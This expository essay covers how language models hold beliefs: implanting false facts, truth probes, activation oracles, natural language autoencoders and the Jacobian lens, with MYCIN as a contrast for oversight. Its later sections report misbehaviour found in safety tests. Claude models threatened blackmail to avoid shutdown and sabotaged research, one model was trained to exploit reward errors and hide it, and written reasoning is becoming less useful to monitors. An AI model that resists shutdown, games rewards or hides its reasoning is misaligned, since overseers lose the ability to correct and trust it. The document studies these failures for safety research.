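This model is still the closest of these systems to elaboration tolerance, because adding one sentence changes its answers to many questions. Training taught it a general way to use such sentences, but each new fact stays in the text. As with MeLLo, the knowledge that is easy to change is outside the weights.

### Separate facts or a web of dispositions

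If weights stored facts as separate records, changing one would leave the others alone, and the new version would appear wherever the old one had. The rank-one edit achieves some of this, and implanted facts that are plausible come closer. But when a model's answers rely on the inverse cube law in one task and contradict it in another, they do not seem to come from a single record. It is more natural to say that the model has several dispositions to answer in certain ways in certain contexts, and that finetuning changed only some of them.

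Such dispositions might form a web in which each supports others. Hase and colleagues borrow this image from the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian, who held in 1970 that any belief can be overturned, but central ones less easily. Slocum and colleagues found something similar across their 24 claims. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false version accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. A supporter of separate records could reply that ordinary training repeats basic facts more often and therefore stores them more firmly. Testing the two explanations would require facts that appear equally often in the training text but differ in how many other facts depend on them.

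The connections in the network may also differ from those that people would draw. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that the side effects of edits come mainly from correlations among the model's internal representations. The blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* used probes to test whether implanting a claim also changed a model's related beliefs. For example, the discovery of a new planet makes it more likely that astronomy textbooks will need updating. In a model with 3 billion weights, related beliefs consistently shifted in the expected direction, but unrelated ones shifted too. In a model with 8 billion weights, unrelated beliefs were steadier, but related ones did not always shift strongly.

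The clearest sign of a web is that implanting one false fact can weaken a model's general ability to tell real things from fictional ones. In a test that Nutter and colleagues (2026) devised and Sutradhar and Roger used, a model judges whether each item is real or fictional. The score is the average probability it gives to "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented mineral called orrenite. Models that had each learned one false fact from synthetic documents scored much lower on this test, though their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Learning the false fact had apparently made them readier to treat other things as real.

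The model with the special field kept most of this ability, although its training covered far more false claims. The field probably helped because the model could predict each document from the sentence in the field, so training put less pressure on it to change what it treated as true in general. The extra training examples without a fact in the field may also have helped.

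## Can a network's beliefs be read from its activations?

A programmer could check whether Nilsson's robot believed that blue things are boxes by printing out its memory and looking for that sentence. A language model's weights contain no such sentences. Researchers can ask the model what it believes, but a model can be wrong about itself, as Claude was when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. Many researchers therefore try to use a model's activations to find out what it takes to be true.

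### Probes

The most common tool is the probe, the kind of small classifier that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on their models' activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes for truth on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token at each layer by 4,096 numbers. They ran about 1,600 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" through the model, half of them true. From each run they recorded the activations at the final full stop, because attention can bring information from the whole sentence to that position. After subtracting the average over the training sentences, they fitted

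$$P(\text{true})=\sigma(w\cdot h),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of the same length, and $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability. Training adjusts only $w$, not the model's own weights, until true sentences get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0. The researchers then tested the probe on the 30% of sentences they had kept out of training. They call $w$ a truth direction because the probe's answer depends only on how far the activations lie along it.

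### Contrast-consistent search

A probe like this learns from answers that people already know. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained one without any answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. If the probe gives the statement the probability $p(x^+)$ and its negation $p(x^-)$, training minimises

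$$L=\underbrace{\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. Take "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France":

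| "In France" | "Not in France" | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although one of them has true and false swapped. The method sorts statements into two opposed groups, but someone still has to decide which group is true. The method was on average about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers across six models and ten sets of questions, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly.

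Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of statements, such as whether a statement has an even number of letters, instead of truth. If a statement has the property, the probe gives 1 to the statement and 0 to its negation. If it doesn't, the probe gives 0 to the statement and 1 to its negation. The loss is zero because the probe's outputs for every pair are perfectly consistent and perfectly confident.

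The researchers showed this in practice by having a model judge film reviews, each with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random. The probe often learned to separate the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were positive. When the prompt included the opinion of an invented character called Alice, the probe often tracked her opinion. The search finds whatever division stands out most in the activations. This is a serious problem for reading beliefs, because a model that predicts people's writing has to track what writers think, and a writer's opinions can be as consistent as the truth.

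### Truth directions and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labelled statements on simple subjects such as the locations of cities. They found that a flat boundary separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes this pattern as holding across families of models. One of the 2023 paper's probes needs no training beyond computing two averages, because its direction is the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones. A direction learned on one subject often worked on others. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false, by shifting its activations along the direction.

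Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) were more sceptical. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they tested earlier truth probes on negated versions of the statements the probes had learned from, and the probes failed. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations are just two numbers. The first is positive when the city and the place belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not", and the second is positive when the sentence is true. In an early layer the first number is large and the second small, and in a later layer it is the other way round:

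| Sentence | True? | Early layer | Score | Later layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 0.2) | 1.04 | (0.2, 1) | 1.04 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | (−1, −0.2) | −1.04 | (−0.2, −1) | −1.04 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | (−1, 0.2) | −0.96 | (−0.2, 1) | 0.96 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (1, −0.2) | 0.96 | (0.2, −1) | −0.96 |

Each layer's scores come from a difference-of-means probe trained only on the sentences without "not". The probe's direction is (1, 0.2) in the early layer and (0.2, 1) in the later one, and a positive score means "true". Both probes classify every training sentence correctly, but the early one misclassifies every negated sentence.

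Poulis and colleagues found much the same in Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, their probe separated true from false sentences about cities almost perfectly when the sentences had no negation, but between layers 4 and 10 it mislabeled nearly all the negated ones. By the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked on both. At layer 7, about 38% of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that tracks whether a sentence would be true without its "not", against about 10% along a direction that tracks whether the sentence is true as written. The two were level at layer 12, and the second direction accounted for more after that.

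Probes for simple facts still do poorly when a model has to work something out. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction. Sums with several operations caused similar problems.

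The truth direction also depends on wording. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. But adding the question also let probes trained on single sums perfectly separate true from false statements about cities. These models had 2 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may have more stable directions.

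### What would make it a belief

A successful probe shows that researchers can decode some information from the activations. Whether the model uses that information is a separate question, as it was with Yetman's map. To find out, researchers change the activations and watch the output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Probes could read the colour of the tile on each square from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activity for a black tile to that for a white one, the network made moves that suited the changed board.

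We might still hesitate to call this belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for it in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, which we can apply to the direction that Poulis and colleagues found with plain sentences about cities:

| Standard | What it requires | The direction for cities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is right where we would expect the model to know the answer | Almost perfect from layer 4 |
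| Coherence | It respects logical relations, such as negation | Fails in early layers, succeeds on negation from the middle layers |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | Extends to pairs of facts but not to counting, and changes with the wording of the prompt |
| Use | The model relies on it for its output | Untested here, though Marks and Tegmark's interventions on similar statements suggest it |

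The direction in the middle layers is therefore a good candidate for what the model believes about the locations of cities, but it is unlikely to be a general record of what the model takes to be true. Such a record would be possible if the model kept its knowledge in a single store of statements.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

A model can also contain information that it never gives in an answer. To measure this, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled up to 1,000 answers to each factual question and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They define a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For example, two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, and if the correct answer scores higher in four of them, the model's knowledge of the fact is 0.67.

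A model's knowledge of a fact can be measured by scoring possible answers to a question and checking whether the correct ones rank above the wrong ones. The score can be external, such as the probability the model gives to an answer, or internal, from a probe on the activations after the model has read the question and the answer. Across three open models, the internal scores showed on average 40% more knowledge than the external ones. In some cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model did not produce that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

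This fits the evidence that models often fail to recall facts that their weights contain. But recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and a probe trained on labelled answers may combine clues that the model never combines. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, the hidden facts would hardly count as beliefs, since the model does not act on them when it answers. They are more like the owners of numbers in Kirsh's telephone directory, which are listed but hard to look up.

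### A log of thoughts

Chalmers argues that researchers should aim for propositional interpretability, which means reading a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is hot or wanting it to be hot. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could be part of "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters as much as the proposition, since a system that believes a war has started differs greatly from one that has a war as its goal.

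The long-term aim is a "thought log", which would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log doesn't require a separate inner state for each belief, so the research programme could go ahead even if Ramsey and colleagues were right about networks. It doesn't require a mind either, since Chalmers is willing to count a thermostat's representation of the temperature as an attitude in a generalised sense.

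He finds obstacles in every current method:

- Causal tracing and ordinary probes deal with one proposition at a time, chosen in advance, so they can't log a thought that nobody anticipated. A probe also needs examples whose truth somebody already knows.
- Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active features out of millions, need no list of propositions. But they mostly yield concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and don't show how concepts combine. The feature for that bridge also responds to other bridges.
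- Written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it can misstate the reasons for an answer and leave much out.

None of the methods that read activations extends in any obvious way from beliefs to goals and probabilities.

Some difficulties would remain even with better instruments. A system that believes one thing arguably also believes everything that follows from it, which was Newell's point about the knowledge level, so a log of its beliefs can include only some of them. There is also no complete theory of what determines an inner state's meaning. Some theories appeal to information (what the state correlates with) and others to use (what it causes), and Chalmers notes that neither seems sufficient by itself. A state's meaning may also depend on the system's surroundings, in which case the weights and activations would not be enough to determine it.

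### Activation oracles

Since Chalmers wrote, researchers have built tools that turn activations into words without a new probe for each proposition. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs from a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the recorded activations at the placeholders, rescaled to match the size of the activations already there. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the instructions the other model had received, or which words came before or after the words whose activations were recorded.

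The researchers tested the oracle on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models help a user guess a word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle had never trained on activations from these models, and the word was not in the text the models were reading. The oracle still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting a model's internals. The margin was smaller on a task with hidden instructions, at 59% compared with 52%.

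*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vague answers and invented details among the faults of activation oracles. An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and then working from that text, as any reader could. Its answer would then show what text the model had processed, but not what the model had inferred from it.

### Natural language autoencoders

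The question can also prompt an invention. One oracle, asked about a response on electronic locks, explained the response with a story about users choosing memorable codes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report this example and propose a method that needs no question. It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study:

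1. The verbalizer receives one list of activations, $h$, and writes a description of it, $z$, in fewer than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations, giving $\hat h(z)$.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error $\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$. The idea is that if the activations $h$ can be rebuilt from the description $z$, then $z$ must contain the information in them. The researchers' autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in activations, where always guessing the average would recover none.

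This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking as it read a text. They later checked whether the two models were using a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

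They also tested whether the descriptions were accurate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and was about to write the second. The description indicated that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, and Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate trace of its features found that one for numbers ending in 91 was active before it called the calculator.

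Claims about what a model suspects are harder to check. The descriptions often indicated that Opus thought it was taking a test. The researchers couldn't confirm this directly, but signs of suspicion became more common when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being tested, and tended to become rarer when they rewrote test questions as realistic requests. On seven of sixteen evaluations, the descriptions showed suspicion in more than 5% of the transcripts, although the model never mentioned any. But on one evaluation the model wrote that it suspected a test, and the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of that suspicion.

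Many details in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. According to the blog post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of its claims about named things and 24% of its claims about details were. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true.

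The post also tests whether accurate reconstruction requires accurate descriptions. It compares two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one trained normally and one that started from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The normal one recovered 70% of the variation and the other 68%, although 99.3% of the second's claims were implausible. One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last token of each text correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on that part of the description. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each summary recovered 67%. Only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims were plausible, far fewer than for Anthropic's larger one, so the experiment provides little evidence about how accurate the best descriptions are. It does show that a good reconstruction score is not evidence that any particular sentence in a description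 is true.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the activations there would change the activations in the last layer, at the same position and at later ones:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad \text{scores}=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)$$

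$\mathbb{E}$ averages over a thousand texts, so it captures what the activations dispose the model to say in general, not just in one sentence. The function norm rescales the result, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to score every possible next token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers measured how far the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 70% of the time.

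Swapping one pattern in a model's activations can change its answers to many questions. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. This kind of swap worked in 76 of 192 trials across several subjects, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. McCarthy hoped that statements could be reused in this way, and these results show that a pattern of activations can be too, to some extent.

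Other abilities don't depend on the pattern. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently has the information in more than one form, and uses one form to write and another to answer questions about the language. This is close to the old contrast between knowing how and knowing that.

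The lens captures only a small part of the activations, since the directions it finds account for at most 10% of their variation at any layer. It also can't name concepts that need more than one token, and the researchers can't interpret some of its readouts. Most importantly, it doesn't show how concepts combine. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought that spiders have eight legs or from the thought that they don't. Chalmers raised the same problem with "kill" and "humans".

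In their work on belief depth, Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in the readout while a model processed a false fact. Many of these words appeared for the original model, but the model they had trained to accept facts from a special field produced about as few as it did for true facts. This is consistent with the trained model having accepted the false fact, but it could also have represented doubt in a part of the activations that the lens can't read.

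A blog post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the lens predicted tokens worse on two small, old models than the logit lens did, a simpler method that skips $J_\ell$. The author is a self-described beginner, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

### Reading a model while it runs

All these experiments read activations that a model produces while it processes text. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which a person has even when asleep. In a network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. A tool that reads activations can find a dispositional belief only if a prompt activates it, so researchers have to guess which prompt will.

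Researchers also have to choose the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of those errors. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations sometimes named the study, even on unrelated prompts, but only when the autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network. Descriptions from an autoencoder that read a later layer never mentioned the scoring system.

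The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the same model, so its weights also contained the study. The name may therefore have come partly from those weights, not only from the activations the verbalizer was describing.

The Jacobian lens can also be applied to weights by treating a neuron's output pattern as a list of activations. Geva and colleagues similarly matched the values in feed-forward layers to words. This shows which words a component tends to promote, but a single word such as "Paris" doesn't express a belief about Paris. None of these tools can list a model's beliefs from its weights alone.

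## What the old arguments imply for oversight

People who oversee an AI system want to know why it does what it does, and to correct it when it goes wrong. Those who favoured stated knowledge expected statements to help with both. Written out, their argument has three premises:

1. People can read the system's statements.
2. Those statements produce the system's behaviour.
3. Changing a statement changes the behaviour to match.

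A supervisor can find the cause of a mistake by reading and remove it by editing if people can read the system's statements, those statements produce its behaviour, and deleting one also removes its effects. Each of these premises needs its own support. Anyone can read a company's published safety policy, but the staff may ignore it. Machine code produces a computer's behaviour, but almost nobody can read it. Deleting a statement may not undo the conclusions that a system has already drawn from it, as with Nilsson's robot.

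### How MYCIN explained itself

MYCIN was a medical program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s. It questioned a doctor about a patient, worked out which bacteria were probably causing an infection, and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred rules. Under Rule 9, for example, if an organism was round and gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), MYCIN concluded with a certainty of 0.8 out of 1 that it was *Neisseria*.

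A separate program, the rule interpreter, worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could give an identity. If a rule needed a fact that MYCIN lacked, the interpreter made finding that fact a new goal and pursued it with other rules or by asking the doctor.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program MYCIN answered questions about its own reasoning. MYCIN kept a record of every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and the condition on which a rule failed. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed Rule 37. Because the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, it probably belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, if the infection had not come from the hospital.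 A second WHY displayed the rule that needed the family in order to identify the organism. The doctor could type HOW to see where a condition had come from. MYCIN had used another rule to conclude that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, and the doctor had entered the stain result.

These explanations were reliable because MYCIN generated them from the same rules that determined its behaviour. Programmers had built every rule from a library of 60 functions and written an English template for each function. To explain a step, the program filled in the templates for the rule that the interpreter was using, so a change to the rule changed both the behaviour and the explanation.

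The guarantee did not cover the interpreter. Scott and colleagues wrote a small program for each type of question and built their own knowledge of the interpreter into it, instead of trying to make the explanation program read the interpreter's code. If someone had changed how the interpreter chose rules without updating these programs, MYCIN's explanations of its own behavior could have been wrong.

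### Correcting a mistake by adding a rule

TEIRESIAS was a program that let doctors correct MYCIN without knowing how to program. To demonstrate it, Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, deleted one of MYCIN's rules and showed how an expert could track down the fault. MYCIN now named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of an infection. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus*, were missing. The correction went as follows:

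1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced the conclusion about *Pseudomonas*. One of its conditions was that MYCIN did not know the organism's family.
2. The expert approved the rule but answered that MYCIN should have known the family, which was Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have reached this conclusion and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert judged that both had been right to fail, so a rule had to be missing.
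4. The expert typed a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS translated it into code and back into English, and the expert corrected the result. TEIRESIAS also pointed out that similar rules usually mention where the organism entered the body, and the expert agreed to add that condition.
5. TEIRESIAS ran the case again, and MYCIN gave the answers the expert wanted.

One new rule corrected three errors in MYCIN. Once the program could work out the organism's family, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule used the family to conclude that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were likely. This is close to what McCarthy wanted from his advice taker.

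The demonstration was easier than a real correction would be, because Davis had removed a rule known to work with the others. Davis also assumed that the interpreter was sound and separable from the medical knowledge. If the interpreter was at fault, an expert could only report that the answer was wrong even though every step looked right.

### What the rules left out

MYCIN's designers expected that students could learn from its rules. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tested this with GUIDON, a program that used the rules to teach medical students. GUIDON could not justify the rules or fully explain MYCIN's approach to diagnosis, because MYCIN did not include the reasons for its rules or a description of its approach.

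MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight, but it had no record of the reason, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can decide to break the rule when the infection might kill the child. Knowing the reasons also helps with cases that no rule covers. When a form of meningitis from California's San Joaquin Valley appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, among people who had not visited the valley, experts could work out that unusual winds had carried the organism there. MYCIN's rules could not have produced that diagnosis.

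The strategy was missing because it lay in the order of the rules' conditions. In logic, the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference. MYCIN's interpreter, however, took them one at a time, so their order determined what the program did next. The rule that started every consultation had three conditions:

1. Gather information about the patient's cultures and current treatment.
2. Decide whether the organisms in the cultures need treatment.
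3. Consider whether there is circumstantial evidence for other organisms.

This is a procedure in the form of a rule. Another rule concludes that certain bacteria are likely if the patient has bacterial meningitis, is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The age condition is there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, which works only if that condition comes first. A reader might mistake it for evidence about the bacteria.

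Clancey found that MYCIN followed a nine-step plan. It asked whether there was an infection, then what kind, and eventually whether it was bacterial and which bacteria to treat. The plan moved sensibly from the general to the specific, but it was "procedurally embedded in the rules", so Clancey had to deduce it by diagramming which rules led to which goals. But when several rules led to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them, an order that had no significance. Someone reading the rules could not tell the deliberate order from the accidental one. Cummins's fault-finding program also had knowledge embedded in the order of its steps, since it checked the capacitors only after the power supply.

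The doctors who followed such rules often could not explain them either. Some explanations people give are false but useful. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember a correct rule.

Clancey and colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge in a new system, NEOMYCIN, which took many hours of discussion with MYCIN's original authors. NEOMYCIN states its strategy in general rules, such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them", and labels the causes of each disease as common or unusual. The rule about unusual causes comes after the one about common causes, and NEOMYCIN marks this order as deliberate. People can therefore read more of the strategy in NEOMYCIN than in MYCIN, although an interpreter still has to carry out the rules.

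Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, described explanations of rules as "post-hoc design rationales". They help people improve a rule and understand why somebody wrote it, but do not prove that it is correct.

MYCIN's rules met all three premises fairly well. Anyone could read a rule, the rules produced the program's behaviour, and changing a rule changed that behaviour. But someone who had read every rule would still not have known the program's strategy or the reasons behind the rules. Similarly, researchers who could describe every component of a neural network clearly and accurately in a sentence would still have to find out what the components do together, and some of that might depend on the order in which the network uses them.

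### The premises applied to neural networks

Overseers of a neural network have to read the model's answers and written reasoning, or descriptions that researchers derive from its activations. Written reasoning is the nearest equivalent of MYCIN's record of goals, but it may be covering less of what models do. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability researchers worry that models will do more of their thinking without words as they become more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In response to its concern, Anthropic's team is putting more effort into tools that read activations, but these still get many details wrong.

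The premise that readable statements produce the behaviour is harder to satisfy. MYCIN's explanations and actions came from the same rule, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 had little to do with how it got the answer. *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) gives a reason to expect such gaps. A representation is a stand-in for something else, and only the thing itself is a completely accurate one. Every other representation leaves something out and may add features that the original lacks.

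Davis and colleagues were discussing how programs represent the outside world, such as the parts of a bicycle that a program plans to assemble, but their point also applies to descriptions of a neural network. Such a description, even one the network wrote itself, is a report on the network's knowledge. Deleting a sentence from it leaves the network unchanged, whereas deleting a rule from MYCIN changes the diagnoses it gives.

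Davis and colleagues make an exception for formal objects, such as mathematical expressions, which a computer can hold with perfect accuracy. MYCIN's rules were formal objects, so its explanations could show exactly the rules its interpreter used. A network's weights are formal objects too, and anyone who has them can copy them perfectly, but the copy is no easier to read than the original. People need to check any readable description against the network, because it has to simplify. The best check is to change what it describes in the network and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, as researchers did when they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse".

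The premise about changing statements holds somewhat better, since researchers can implant some facts so that models use them in many tasks. But the consequences often don't follow as they did in TEIRESIAS, where one new rule corrected three errors because other rules used its conclusion. An edited network may recall a new fact and still not use it in a longer chain of reasoning. The expert using TEIRESIAS had also found out why MYCIN made the mistake before adding the rule, whereas developers who train a model further often know only that it made a mistake. If the model then handles the same case correctly, it may have learned something general, or only how to handle that case.

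### Knowledge that serves any purpose

McCarthy valued facts for being reusable, but they can also be reused to do harm. Knowing how a disease spreads helps doctors stop it and could help someone else spread it. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline is useful for little except preventing a prescription, but the reason behind the rule can justify an exception, which saves a child's life in Clancey's example. An AI system that understands why its overseers keep a log can keep a more useful log, but can also falsify one more convincingly.

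Removing dangerous facts from the training text may not be enough to prevent misuse, because a model may infer a fact that no text states, as GPT-3.5 did with "City 50337". Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes confining knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses to particular modules in a language model, which developers can then switch on or off. This would make Nilsson's separation between knowledge and the process that uses it a safety measure. It can work only to the extent that the knowledge stays in its module, and networks trained in the ordinary way only partly separate facts from skills.

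Knowledge can also be reused in unintended and harmful ways. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) explains a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. Language models learn from internet text, which includes discussions of AI risk and stories about malicious AI systems. What a model learns about how AI systems behave in stories might affect its own behavior.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one of their fictional scenarios, designed to tempt a model to misbehave, a company is about to shut the model down, and the model has emails showing that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers think the models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction would. In a related scenario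 about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that its training in good behaviour was partly tied to the character called Claude, and that its general expectations about AI shaped its behaviour when the AI had another name.

### Training on stated principles

If reasons are more reusable than rules, training a model on the reasons for good behaviour might help it behave well in situations that nobody anticipated. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes in detail the values and behaviour it intends its models to have, and gives reasons for them. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training on principles like these works better than training on examples of the right action.

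They began with the obvious remedy. They generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the test scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI refused to misbehave. Then they used responses in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values. In a third set of data, the AI faced no dilemma itself. A user did, and the AI gave careful advice. The final step in preparing this third set was to have Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

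| Further training | Amount of training text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI refuses to misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI refuses and discusses its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user, without the final rewriting | 3 million tokens | 19% |

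Training on advice worked about as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test. It also generalised better, giving the best overall score for avoiding misbehaviour on a broader set of automated audits. Training on refusals in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test scenarios but did not improve the audit scores. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can hide a problem without solving it. Such training is like the expert using TEIRESIAS to teach MYCIN the right answer for one patient instead of the missing rule.

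The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good responses. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations covering the same material. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while conversations mostly teach them how to use what they know. A conversation might also teach the model that the assistant makes up answers to questions about the constitution.

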